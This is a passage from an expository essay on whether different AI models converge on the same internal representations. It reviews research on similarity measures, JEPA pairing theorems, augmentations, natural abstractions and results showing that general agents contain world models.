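Nielsen and colleagues also trained real classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found some that performed similarly well but had quite dissimilar codes. They define another distance between predictions, based on log-probabilities, and show that models a small distance apart must have similar codes. The two compass models are far apart by this measure because it also counts the ratios between tiny probabilities.

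Language models probably have less of this freedom. A photograph usually has one correct label, but a sentence can continue in several plausible ways, and a good model has to get their relative probabilities right. Still, capability alone doesn't explain agreement between capable models.

### Why untrained models can be more alike

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested how much agreement comes from architecture. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to versions of those models with random weights. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher among the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

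Chance can't explain the overlap, since random lists of five neighbours among 800 problems would match less than 1% of the time. A more likely explanation is that untrained transformers mix their inputs in similar ways, so problems with similar wording get similar codes in all of them. High similarity between trained models therefore isn't by itself evidence that they have learned the same concepts, or any concepts.

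Usama and Chang go further and argue that the agreement remaining after training comes from shared architecture and shared data statistics, but the comparison doesn't establish this. Two blank tax forms are more alike than two forms that honest accountants have filled in for the same client, yet you can still learn something about the client from what the completed forms have in common. Training may remove agreement about wording while creating agreement about meaning, and a single similarity score can't distinguish the two effects. The result also concerns the level of agreement, whereas the Platonic hypothesis is that agreement increases as models become more capable.

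Elsewhere in the same paper, trained models score 0.897 on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones, with neighbour overlaps of 0.645 and 0.584. The untrained scores fall between these figures. The smaller sets of problems may explain part of the gap, since they raise neighbour overlap, but Usama and Chang don't reconcile the two sets of results. The claim that trained models are *less* alike than untrained ones is therefore tentative until it is replicated.

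They also found that CKA averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model's codes begin to indicate whether it will answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after that. Except in mathematics, models were more alike on the problems that most of them got wrong. Both results are more consistent with models encoding a question in similar ways and then processing it differently than with models agreeing mainly because they represent the world accurately.

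### Human records and the world they record

Several explanations remain for the agreement between vision and language models, and the simplest is shared data. People photograph dogs and write about them, so both kinds of model get a lot of information about dogs, much of it from the same websites. Both would then form the concept of a dog whether or not a mind with other interests would.

Human instruments may also explain some of the agreement between models. An ordinary camera records roughly the light that human eyes can see, at a resolution and speed that suit human viewers. Microphones cover the range of human hearing. Even telescopes and medical scanners measure what their builders chose to look for, based on some theory. Collecting more kinds of data doesn't remove this human influence, because people designed the new instruments too. On this explanation, models converge on the world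 as humans record it, and a learner with different senses might converge on something else.

This objection is fair against the claim that models have found the one true description of reality, but weaker against the claim that their concepts are real. A photographer decides whether to take a picture of a dog, but doesn't decide that dogs have fur, ears and a tail together. Choices about what to photograph can still create associations in the pictures. If people mostly photograph dogs on lawns and wolves in snow, models trained on those pictures may agree on a concept of wolves that is partly about snow.

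*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises a philosophical version of this worry. It draws on Jerry Fodor's question of what makes a mental state represent dogs if a horse in poor light can also trigger it. Similarity scores compare how models arrange a set of inputs, but they can't determine whether the shared arrangement represents dogs, dogs or badly lit horses, or animals on lawns. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence supports only a weaker claim, that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. To support a stronger claim, researchers would have to study what a model uses each part of its internal code for.

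Models trained on neither photographs nor text provide a test of the instruments explanation. Shi and colleagues describe two studies of models that predict the energies of groups of atoms. Edamadaka and colleagues found strong agreement between two such models, Orb and MACE, when they averaged the codes over each whole structure. Li and Walsh compared single atoms in crystals and found almost no overlap between an atom's neighbours in Orb's codes and its neighbours in the codes of models such as MACE. Agreement can evidently occur outside everyday human subjects, but here too it depends on what one compares.

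Bangachev and colleagues give the most developed argument that the agreement comes from the world. They propose that every model represents an object as roughly a weighted sum of directions, one for each of the object's attributes, such as fur or long ears. The attributes depend only on the object, while the directions and weights depend on the model's architecture and training, and limited data add noise. If the noise is small and the directions are nearly at right angles to each other, objects that share many attributes end up near each other in every model, though the larger geometry can differ. This would explain why models agree more on which objects are neighbours than on the distances between them.

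Their experiments are consistent with this. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a code as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Vision and language models often agreed more on these features than on the original codes. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more on common words. The error shrank roughly as one over the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common had about half the error.

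Shared data would explain the frequency result just as well, since a word that is common in one collection of English text is usually common in another. The theory also assumes that every attribute of an object carries substantial weight in every model. View design can break this assumption. When the views included colour distortion, von Kügelgen and colleagues' network gave background hue almost no weight, although each scene still had a background colour. Bangachev and colleagues explain why models that keep the same attributes agree, but not why they would all keep the same attributes.

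### Changing only the augmentations

The most direct test of step 3 would hold the photographs, architecture, loss and training procedure fixed, change only the augmentations, and measure whether the resulting networks agree. None of the studies of agreement above does this. Huh and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues, and Ciernik and colleagues compared existing models that differ in many ways, and Shi and colleagues varied the loss and the training procedure but not the augmentations.

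Von Kügelgen and colleagues' networks come close, because they shared scenes, architecture and loss. The researchers measured what each code contained, not how similar the codes were, but we can guess the similarity from the contents. The network trained on large crops kept mainly hues, and the one trained with colour distortion kept mainly class and position, so these two would probably share few neighbours. The two networks trained with both crops and colour distortion scored similarly on most properties, even though their crops differed in size, so they would probably share many.

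Neighbour overlap isn't the ideal measure for this purpose, because it has the same value in both directions. Suppose one network encodes only an object's class and another encodes both class and hue. The first discards everything the second discards, and also discards hue. To detect this difference, researchers can alter an image in ways that leave the first network's code unchanged and check whether the second network's code changes. Images that a model encodes identically are called model metamers. A brown dog and a grey dog would be metamers for the first network but not for the second.

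A good experiment would train networks with a wide range of augmentations, using several random seeds for each to measure how much networks differ when their design is the same. If the networks kept a concept under most of the augmentations, including ones designed for purposes other than recognising objects, their shared design could not explain why they agree on it. A concept they kept only under augmentations designed for recognising objects would be a designer-relative abstraction in those networks, however many of them agreed on it.

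## Does the environment itself fix the right pairs?

An experiment that compares augmentations treats every way of making pairs as a choice for the designer. A defender of natural abstractions can object that cropping is something an engineer does to a picture, whereas two photographs of the same dog, or the sight and sound of it barking, are observations of one thing. What those observations have in common comes from the dog. If the environment supplies such pairs, models that learn from them may agree because their data comes from the same world, and their designers only collected what was there.

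Balestriero and LeCun (2026) state this reply most exactly, in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, belongs to a family of methods that LeCun proposed in 2022. It learns to predict the code of one view from the code of its partner. In the version the theorems cover, prediction just means matching the two codes, and a second loss term prevents collapse.

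### Scenes on a graph

The idealised world has a finite number of states, which we can think of as scenes. Each scene can be observed through photographs or captions, and no two scenes look or read the same. The positive pairs define a graph with one point per scene, in which two points are linked more strongly the more often a positive pair joins an observation of one scene with an observation of the other. For an ideal learner in this world, the graph contains everything that matters about the pairs.

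Suppose the code $h$ is a single number with mean 0 and variance 1, so that it can't collapse. The average squared difference within pairs is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(h(z) - h(z'))^2\right] = 2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[h(z)h(z')],$$

so the best code is the one that correlates most strongly across pairs. Take an invented world with three equally common scenes: a dog, a wolf and a teapot. The last three columns below give the loss of three codes under three pairing rules. Under the second rule, a dog has a wolf as its partner 20% of the time and vice versa. Under the third, dogs and teapots mix in the same way.

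| Code | Dog | Wolf | Teapot | Loss, pairs within one scene | Loss, some dog–wolf pairs | Loss, some dog–teapot pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot apart | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Wolf apart | 0.71 | −1.41 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Dog and wolf at opposite ends | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The best code separates teapots from animals if some pairs join dogs with wolves, but it separates wolves from dogs and teapots if some pairs instead join dogs with teapots, perhaps because both are found in homes.

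A code of $k$ numbers works the same way. The ideal solution consists of the $k$ functions that correlate most strongly across pairs while staying uncorrelated with one another. These functions are eigenvectors of the graph, and together they form the spectral embedding. If the graph's eigenvectors have correlations $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ across pairs, the lowest possible loss is $2\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-\mu_i)$. The solution is unique up to a rotation if there is a gap ($\mu_k > \mu_{k+1}$). Otherwise two functions tie for the last place in the code.

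Balestriero and LeCun prove in Theorem 1 that if models of different kinds of data share one graph, and the best solution is unique up to rotation, then all of them learn the same representation up to rotation. The proof takes a few lines. Since every scene has exactly one photograph and one caption, the image model and the text model both assign codes to scenes and minimise the same loss, and neither needs data from the other.

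Both sides of the dispute can use this theorem, because it requires the models to share a graph but doesn't require the graph to be sensible. Suppose an image team and a caption team used the same random piles, like the coin-toss team's, and both drew partners at random from within each pile. Pile membership would have a correlation of 1 across pairs, and every function unrelated to it would have a correlation of 0. The image model and the text model would agree perfectly about a meaningless category. This supports the designer's side, because sharing pairs is enough for agreement. To use the theorem, the defender also needs the claim that the world gives everyone the same pairs without anyone coordinating.

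### Pairs that never leave the scene

The obvious candidates for such pairs are two photographs, or two descriptions, of the same scene. Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, shows that in the idealised world these pairs determine almost nothing. The graph links each scene only to itself, so all the correlations equal 1, there is no gap, and every suitably normalised function of the scene is a perfect solution.

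The column of zeros in the table is a small case of this. An image model could place the dog and the wolf at opposite ends while a text model set the teapot apart. Both models would have zero loss, but their codes would be uncorrelated. Li calculates that for 60 scenes and codes of eight numbers, the set of perfect solutions has 436 dimensions, while the rotations of any one solution cover only 28. The problem disappears only when the code has enough numbers to represent every function of the scene at once.

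Theorem 1 assumes a unique solution, which is possible because the theorem allows pairs that join different but related scenes. So Li hasn't found a mistake in the proof. But something then has to determine which scenes are related, and "two photographs of one scene" doesn't. In *Platonic Reasoning*, a follow-up from November, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) accept the underlying point that exact same-scene pairs leave no gap, so the learner is free to choose among functions of the scene.

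Real captions are vague, and Li also analyses observations that leave the scene uncertain. With such observations, same-scene pairs can have a unique solution. Suppose that four in ten captions of the dog and of the wolf say only "an animal". That caption is sometimes paired with "a dog" and sometimes with "a wolf", so a code with zero loss has to treat all three captions alike. The only remaining solution is the code that separates the teapot from the two animals, even though both captions in every pair describe the same scene.

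With this rescue, the defender concedes that the missing link comes from how people describe things. Captions that read only "something in a kitchen" would have linked the dog with the teapot. Also, nothing guarantees that photographs are ambiguous between the same scenes as captions, and if they aren't, the image model and the text model have different graphs.

### Observations and edits

Balestriero and LeCun's Theorem 2 covers different graphs. If $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ are the two spectral embeddings, each with $k$ numbers, then

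$$\min_{Q}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Phi_1(z) - Q\,\Phi_2(z)\rVert^2} \;\le\; \frac{2\sqrt{2k}}{\delta}\,\lVert K_1 - K_2\rVert,$$

where $Q$ is the best rotation, $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the two graphs written as normalised tables, and $\delta$ is the gap $\mu_k - \mu_{k+1}$ in the second graph. Small differences between the pairs do little harm when the gap is wide. The bound is pessimistic: in 300 simulated worlds the actual distance never exceeded 18% of it. Large differences can do real damage, though. If the image team uses some dog–wolf pairs and the caption team some dog–teapot pairs, their codes have a correlation of only 0.5 even after the best change of sign.

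To cover edited pictures, Balestriero and LeCun let each observation include a nuisance, a detail specific to one kind of data and independent of the scene, such as a caption's wording or a photograph's viewpoint. They define good views as separate observations of the same or related scenes, each with its own nuisance. Bad views are two corruptions of a single observation, such as two crops of one photograph. By this definition, DINOv2 and SimCLR both learned from bad views.

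With good views and a gap, the ideal code depends only on the scene. With bad views, it depends on what the corruption preserves. For example, two spans of one caption both keep its author's word choice. If some feature of the wording survives the corruption better than the $k$-th strongest feature of the scene, part of the code will encode wording instead of the scene. When $r$ of the code's $k$ numbers encode nuisance features, its squared distance to any normalised code of another kind of data is at least $2r$, compared with $2k$ for completely unrelated codes.

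"Good" and "bad" here refer only to agreement across kinds of data. Balestriero and LeCun themselves say that a system acting through a camera must keep track of its viewpoint, even though no caption determines it.

The data also help to determine the graph. If enough words are masked in captions of two different scenes, the same fragment may be left, which connects the scenes even though nobody paired them. Literal descriptions mostly overlap with descriptions of similar scenes, but the short texts that websites attach to images may overlap because they mention the same brand. So even a team that writes its own augmentation code doesn't fully control which scenes its pairs connect. Theorem 4 shows that what a model learns is close to the spectral embedding of the graph that its views and data produce together, as long as the pairs don't entangle scene and nuisance too much.

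### Next-token prediction as a way of pairing

Most language models never learned from positive pairs in the ordinary sense, which is why step 3 of the argument had to stretch to cover them. Balestriero and LeCun show that the stretch is smaller than it looks. Let $h(c)$ be the code of some context $c$, such as the first half of a sentence, and let $w_v$ be a vector for each word $v$ in the vocabulary. The usual loss for predicting the next word $y$ is

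$$-\langle h(c), w_y\rangle + \log\sum_{v}\exp\langle h(c), w_v\rangle.$$

The first term pulls the context towards its continuation, as a contrastive loss pulls a view towards its partner. The second term prevents collapse by pushing the context away from the vocabulary as a whole. The positive pair is a context and what follows it in the same document. Its two halves share an author and a style as well as a subject, so on this account next-token prediction uses bad views.

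A second, indirect kind of pairing links contexts that tend to precede the same word. These contexts end up with similar codes, somewhat as if the loss had paired them directly. A rare word such as "teapot" mostly pairs contexts about related things, but "the" pairs contexts about anything. Balestriero and LeCun suggest that this is why language models need so much text before they agree with vision models. They present it as a prediction to test, because their theorems assume one encoder for both views, and next-token prediction determines the codes only up to a general linear map.

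If they are right, the argument about shared design also applies to language models, but engineers do less of the designing. Millions of writers, not laboratory staff, made "barked" follow "the dog", and most of them were trying to say something about a dog.

### Identical texts, different pairs

The first experiments used Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. Balestriero and LeCun trained the same small text encoder from scratch in three ways. One version paired fragments of different captions of the same photograph, another paired fragments of a single caption, and the third predicted the next word. They then measured each encoder's neighbour overlap with DINOv2, which was trained without captions. The overlap was 0.232 for different captions, 0.132 for a single caption and 0.122 for next-word prediction, with 0.01 expected by chance.

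Only the first model's training showed which captions belonged together, which may have given it an unfair advantage. So the researchers also trained the next-word model on captions of the same photograph joined end to end. Its overlap rose only to 0.132, so this information helped much less when the model didn't have to represent matching captions alike.

Videos provide several pictures and several descriptions of each scene, so the researchers could vary both. They used about 7,000 short clips with 20 captions each.

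| Image pairs | Text pairs | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Different frames of a clip | Different captions | 0.067 |
| Crops of one frame | Different captions | 0.059 |
| Different frames of a clip | Parts of one caption | 0.043 |
| Crops of one frame | Parts of one caption | 0.039 |

Pairs of separate observations gave more agreement on both sides, though the effect was small for images. This is the defender's best result. But Balestriero and LeCun also compared the two image models with DINOv2, which was itself trained on pairs of crops. Its overlap was 0.144 with the model trained on crops and 0.132 with the model trained on frames, and the order was the same in all three training runs. As step 3 predicts, DINOv2 agreed more with the model whose pairs resembled its own than with the model whose pairs came from the world. Balestriero and LeCun also interpret the result as showing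 that agreement depends on the training pairs.

The larger experiments used texts attached to as many as 940 million web images. After training on good views, a text model with 109 million parameters had an overlap of 0.184 with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions from the earlier tests of the Platonic hypothesis. The same encoder scored 0.111 when trained with next-token prediction and 0.088 when trained on bad views. Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with over 600 times as many parameters, scored 0.154. The good-view model reached 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, about the same as next-token prediction after 900 million.

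Balestriero and LeCun summarise this as 42 times fewer samples. Li thinks the comparison can't support that figure because the two runs differ in how data is repeated and what counts as a sample. A good-view sample contains three texts, so the saving in words is closer to 14 times. The researchers also didn't score the next-token model before the end of its run, so it may have reached 0.111 much earlier.

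More text from the world didn't make up for the wrong pairs. In a separate set of runs with a fixed amount of training, the bad-view model's overlap stayed between 0.054 and 0.057 as the data grew from the texts of 0.4 million images to those of 51 million. With good views, the overlap rose from 0.090 to 0.115.

### How natural are the good views?

The descriptions of each web image were one text from its website and two from an image captioner that uses CLIP to encode images. Balestriero and LeCun replaced the captioner's texts with a paraphrase of the website's text, written by a language model that wasn't given the image. The score on the texts of about 2 million images fell from 0.107 to 0.060, while bad views of the website texts alone scored 0.055. Most of the advantage at that scale therefore depended on descriptions from a model that had already learned how people match pictures with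 words.

The choice of text mattered even when the views were equally bad. On a larger collection, the captioner's literal descriptions scored 0.092 and the website texts scored 0.056. One would expect such a difference from Theorem 4, because the two kinds of text overlap in different ways.

Balestriero and LeCun also note that they tuned the training settings only for the good-view model, so part of its lead may come from tuning. They add that no experiment meets the conditions of Theorem 1 exactly, since a caption never determines a whole scene and the image models mostly learned from crops. Li sensibly treats the experiments as evidence that the quality of the pairs affects agreement, but not as a test of the theorem.

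A fourth copy of the 109-million-parameter model, trained with twice the effective weight on the term that prevents collapse, scored 0.121, compared with about 0.184 for the other three. The researchers then used the lower weight for all the other runs of that size, so they chose it partly by looking at the benchmark. The average over all four copies is 0.168, which is still above Qwen2.5-72B's score. But doubling this weight changed the score by about as much as switching to next-token prediction did.

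### A regulariser with preferences of its own

*Good Views Are Not Enough* (Xu, 2026) offers a possible reason for that sensitivity. The theorems prevent collapse by whitening, which makes the numbers in a code uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The experiments used a regulariser that also pushes the codes towards a Gaussian distribution. Balestriero and LeCun didn't prove that this version has a unique solution.

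Xu's simplest counterexample has two scenes with two observations each, and a code of one number. A code that depends only on the scene takes just two values, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. Giving the observations of one scene the codes 0.1 and 1.3, and those of the other −0.1 and −1.3, makes the pairs match less well but the distribution more Gaussian. The total loss is then below 0.369, while any code that depends only on the scene has a loss above 0.417. Every optimal code therefore distinguishes between two observations of the same scene, although this doesn't help match the pairs. Swapping those two observations gives a second optimum that isn't a mirror image of the first, so uniqueness fails too. This is a separate problem from Li's, because Xu's pairs link the two scenes and the graph has a gap.

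A second construction has 513 scenes, codes of 512 numbers, and exact whitening in addition to the regulariser. There, a code made entirely of nuisance has a lower total loss (1.27) than any code that depends only on the scene (2.18).

These worlds are contrived. In the second, two scenes account for half of all observations, and Xu can guarantee only that nuisance makes up at least 0.015% of the code's variance in every optimum. A web-sized collection has so many scenes that a code could probably look Gaussian without retaining any nuisance. Nobody has shown that retained nuisance lowered the fourth run's score. Xu does show that pairs from the world don't fully determine what a model keeps, because the loss also affects it. Keeping less isn't always better, since in one of Xu's simulations the code that matched the scene more closely was worse for predicting words.

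### Who decides what counts as one scene?

In the Flickr experiments, two captions counted as describing the same scene if they described the same photograph. The people who assembled the collection chose that rule, and the photographer had already chosen what was in the frame. A picture of a dog on a lawn is an observation of the dog, the lawn and a particular afternoon. A vet might pair it with a picture of the same dog in a clinic, and a gardener might pair it with a picture of the same lawn in winter. Each pair would be two accurate observations of one real thing, but a network trained on the vet's pairs would learn to ignore lawns, while one trained on the gardener's would learn to ignore dogs.

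Video has the same problem in a milder form. Li points out that two frames of a clip show the same state only if the state leaves out the time. Otherwise, they show different states that are close together.

In their follow-up, Balestriero and LeCun say that the split between world and nuisance is "not fixed in advance". They define the state as whatever the two kinds of data share. A website's watermark on a picture therefore belongs to the world if captions name the website, and is nuisance if they never mention it. This definition is workable for aligning pictures with text, but it makes "the scene" depend on what people write down.

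The follow-up also contains a theorem that favours the critic. Under the paper's idealised assumptions, for any fixed image encoder, however it was trained, some way of pairing texts leads a text model to match that encoder as closely as any text model could. This holds even for a network that sorts photographs by background colour, though the closest match the captions allow would be poor.

Balestriero and LeCun searched over ways of making the pairs. They had a language model rewrite each caption under several different instructions, trained a small text model on each resulting set of pairs, and kept the set whose model agreed best with DINOv2. One of the best instructions was to imagine the scene behind the caption and write a new description of it. The language model never saw the photographs. For one photograph of a woman in front of a graffiti-covered wall, it described an ordinary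 tennis court, with a yellow shirt in one version and an orange outfit in another.

These invented rewrites made better pairs than real captions written by different people for the same photograph. After the researchers fitted a rotation between DINOv2 and the text model, the right caption came first among 1,000 for 30.9% of photographs using the rewrites, compared with 24.6% using the real captions. The rewrites also added new text to the training data, which accounts for some of their advantage over fragments of a single caption.

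Balestriero and LeCun observe that the invented colours suit DINOv2. The colours change from one rewrite to the next, so the text model learns to ignore any colour that the caption didn't state, and DINOv2's training distorted colour too. Their results with other image encoders roughly fit this. With the basic instruction, imagined scenes beat real captions by 11% to 20% for four encoders from the DINO family, but by 9% for MAE and 2% for I-JEPA, neither of which relies on colour distortion. These are single runs, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it holds up, the pairs that best made the text model agree with DINOv2 worked partly because they reproduced a decision by DINOv2's designers.

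The environment still limits what models can agree on. No pairing rule lets a text model learn what text doesn't reveal about pictures, and the follow-up proves an upper limit on agreement for that reason. The language model could invent a plausible tennis court only because people had written about many real ones. So the defender can fairly reject the strong conclusion that designers invent what models agree on. The milder conclusion that designers select it still holds, because the vet's pairs and the gardener's pairs are equally available in the world.

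### What a sensor can tell about a gas

Some pairing rules leave less to choose. For example, time links the state of the gas in a sealed box now to its state a minute from now, whatever interests the observer. Martín Soto, another alignment researcher, discussed this case with Wentworth and suggested that pressure is a useful concept only because we care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the position of one molecule would divide up the possible states of the gas differently, and knowing the pressure wouldn't help them.

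Wentworth replied that observers don't have this choice. Because of chaos, an observer without extraordinarily precise measurements of the earlier state can't predict where the molecule will be any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow. Those three quantities are therefore already the summary for anyone with imprecise observations, who can choose only to discard more information. Someone who cares about a very fine detail of the molecule's position can't predict it at all, so they need no summary for that purpose.

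Soto concluded, and Wentworth agreed, that natural abstractions depend on the observer, since observers with different senses could draw different distinctions and might arrive at different summaries.

This concession matters less the more a sensor would have to improve before the summary changed. Suppose each collision multiplies an error in a molecule's position by 100. An instrument a million times more precise would then extend the forecast by only three collisions, which take less than a billionth of a second in ordinary air. Observers with very different instruments would therefore still settle on pressure, volume and temperature. The summary depends on the observer in principle, but it holds for almost all realistic observers.

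Photographs lack this protection. A dog's coat keeps its colour from one minute to the next, so the dynamics don't erase that detail before the second view. Whether two pictures of the dog share a coat colour depends on whether the camera records colour and whether an engineer has distorted it.

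## Do demanding tasks force different systems to agree?

A network that has learned to ignore coat colour will do badly if asked to find the brown dog. This suggests a second reply to the argument about shared design. Engineers may choose the training pairs, but they also want systems that can do many things, and a system can't do many things if it ignores many real features of the world. On this view, different training recipes lead to different concepts only while the systems are weak or specialised.

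### Cheap and correct reasoning

In the comments under Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth replies that an agent can always do without a given abstraction by working at a lower level, for instance by simulating a gas molecule by molecule. This gives correct answers but takes enormous amounts of computation or data. An agent can also use an abstraction that doesn't fit the world, which takes less computation and data but leads to wrong predictions. Wentworth argues that reasoning that is correct and needs little computation or data uses the natural abstractions.

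One commenter took this to mean that naturalness is a matter of degree, with some abstractions requiring fewer resources than others. Wentworth disagreed, again because he thinks the natural abstractions in an environment form a discrete set. Narrow or weak agents use a subset of it, and weak agents with similar senses or goals tend to use similar subsets. A fully general agent must be able to use nearly all of the abstractions, though it may learn some of them only when it needs them. For example, humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human capabilities grew.

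This would explain why the players in Harwood's grid game form different concepts, since each is a narrow agent with its own subset. Another commenter imagined both players on one board. The first player would then have to predict what the second will do, which gives it a reason to learn *rim* and *middle* as well as *top half*.

When Soto raised a similar worry about goals, Wentworth answered that some agents don't learn their goals until late, like someone playing a board game who learns the winning conditions halfway through. Until then, the player does best to gather resources, information and general-purpose tools, because these help with most of the goals that might turn up. Such an agent has to keep track of things that many possible goals would require. If its eventual goal calls for an unusual concept, it can learn the concept once it knows the goal.

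Wentworth also writes that a lack of convergence among systems with different selection pressures, constraints or goals is "one of the most canonical things which would falsify" the hypothesis. For this to count against it, the systems must share most of their environment, their training must reward general-purpose capabilities, and the systems must have acquired those capabilities. The claim that abstractions are discrete also predicts that we won't find agents whose abstractions form a continuum.

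### A memory that serves any game

The argument about late goals has a mathematical version. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". A regulator is anything that controls something else, as a thermostat controls a room. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth objects that they proved much less than this. The best regulators without needless randomness behave as though they first worked out the system's state and then acted on it, but they needn't do this internally. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the simpler corrected versions of the theorem also show nothing about internal structure.

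Wentworth's stronger version, known as the Gooder Regulator theorem, gives the agent its information in two stages. The agent sees an observation $X$ and stores a memory $M$. Later it learns $Y$, which determines the game it plays, and it must act using only $M$ and $Y$. How well it does depends on the state $S$ of some system. The theorem assumes that the agent plays optimally and that its memory holds as little information as optimal play allows. It also assumes that the games are varied enough that whenever two observations justify different beliefs about $S$, the best move differs in at least one game.

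Under these conditions, $M$ is equivalent to the probability distribution $P(S \mid X)$. The memory has to distinguish two observations that justify different beliefs, because some game requires different moves for them. Observations that justify the same beliefs require the same moves in every game, so a minimal memory doesn't distinguish them.

Separating every pair of beliefs takes many different games. Suppose $S$ is whether a blurry picture shows a dog or a cat. If the game is to name the animal, the best move is "dog" whether the chance of a dog is 60% or 70%. To separate those two beliefs, we need something like a bet that costs 65 cents and pays a dollar if the animal is a dog. Separating every pair takes a bet at practically every price.

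The theorem shows only that equivalent information must be present, because $M$ can store the beliefs in any code. It also takes $S$ as given. The memory can drop the animal's colour if $S$ is only the animal's class, but must keep it if $S$ includes colour. The choice of $S$ and of the games therefore determines what the memory must keep, as the choice of pairs does in contrastive training.

### More tasks, fewer representations

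In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues offer a related explanation of convergence. As the number of tasks grows, fewer representations are good enough for all of them, so more general models should have fewer possible solutions. They call this the Multitask Scaling Hypothesis, and credit Cao and Yamins with an earlier version in which easy goals have many solutions and challenging goals have few. They add that common training methods already impose many tasks at once. Predicting the next word, for example, draws on a wide range of skills.

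The eight pictures from the discussion of natural latents, which vary in class, hue and position, let us count the solutions. A representation here is a way of grouping the pictures, and it is adequate for a task if no group contains pictures that need different answers. There are 4,140 possible groupings. If the system has to tell dogs from cats, 225 of them are adequate. If it also has to report the animal's position, 16 are, and if it has to report the hue as well, only one is.

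The hypothesis is right in this small world, but the only grouping that survives puts every picture in its own group, so it keeps all the information without abstracting any of it. The numbers also stay the same if we replace the natural question about hue with a strange one about the XOR category of brown dogs and grey cats, because anyone who knows the class and that answer can work out the hue. The tasks therefore force systems to have the same information, but they don't favour *brown* over the XOR category.

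Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove a result that also covers how a system arranges the information. In their setting, an agent receives noisy and distorted observations of a hidden point in a space of $D$ dimensions. It has to answer many yes-or-no questions at once, each about which side of a flat boundary the point is on, and an optimal agent gives the correct probability for every answer. If there is some noise and the boundaries face enough different directions to span the space, which takes at least $D$ questions, the agent's internal state must encode the best estimate $\mu$ of the point:

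$$\mu = (C^\top C)^{-1}C^\top\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{t}}\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat{Y}) + b\right).$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the list of the agent's probabilities, $C$ and $b$ give the directions and offsets of the boundaries, $\sigma$ is the noise level, $t$ is the number of observations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 84% means the estimate lies one standard error beyond the boundary, so each probability can be converted into a distance. In two dimensions, the distances to two crossing boundaries are enough to locate the point. Without noise, every probability would be 0 or 1 and would show only which side of the boundary the point is on.

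If the agent's output layer uses a standard S-shaped function, the estimate is also approximately a linear function of the internal state. With many randomly oriented boundaries, the directions representing different coordinates approach right angles. In experiments with two hidden coordinates, Vafidis and colleagues fitted a linear decoder to a recurrent network's states using points from three quadrants. It predicted the coordinates in the fourth with a median $r^2$ of 0.96, compared with 0.97 for decoders fitted on all four.

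This is the best formal support for the second reply. Even if two teams wrote entirely different questions, their ideal networks would both contain the same coordinates in an easily readable form, as long as each team's questions spanned the same space. This is stronger agreement than having equivalent information, but weaker than sharing a set of concepts. As with the content and style theorem, the result does not favour two coordinates over their sum and difference. In the trained networks, individual units responded to a mixture of the two coordinates.

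"The same space" is also a demanding condition. If none of a team's questions depends on hue, their boundaries don't span the hue direction, and the network doesn't have to keep it. Vafidis and colleagues say that richer tasks produce finer-grained models of the world. When they apply their theorem to the Platonic hypothesis, they suggest that individuals will converge if they face "similar day-to-day tasks" that together span the space. This suggestion is compatible with the view that agreement reflects shared design.

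### What a capable planner must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from competence at reaching goals. Their environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's success rate on every goal must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible rate. They prove that anyone who can query such an agent can work out, from its choices alone, the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

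$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The method has the agent bet on how often an action will succeed. Before performing the action many times, the agent must commit to getting either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. A competent agent tends to choose the more likely outcome, so we can estimate $P$ from the value of $k$ at which its choice switches. If $P$ is 0.3 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals with 101 steps and 0.007 for goals with 10,001 steps.

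The main result requires multi-step goals, because a second theorem shows that an agent can be optimal for all immediate goals even though its choices reveal nothing about these probabilities. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their environment or choose some actions at random. Acting randomly makes the recovered model less accurate, but a capable agent must still learn about its environment.

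These results again concern equivalent information. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. A table listing the right move for every goal and situation would satisfy the theorem.

The recovered model also isn't an abstraction of the states. If the states of a gas were the positions and velocities of every molecule, the theorem would apply only to agents that could achieve goals about individual molecules, and no realistic agent can. If the states were instead combinations of temperature, pressure and volume, a capable agent would have to know how those quantities change, but whoever chose those states would already have done the abstracting.

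### A better match to the scene and worse predictions

Even when information is present, a system may not be able to use it, as an experiment by Xu shows. It uses a toy world with four equally likely states. Each state combines a scene $S$ with an observation detail $U$, such as the wording of a caption, and both are either 1 or −1. The next token is 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S+2U)}}$$

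and 0 otherwise, so the wording matters more than the scene for predicting it.

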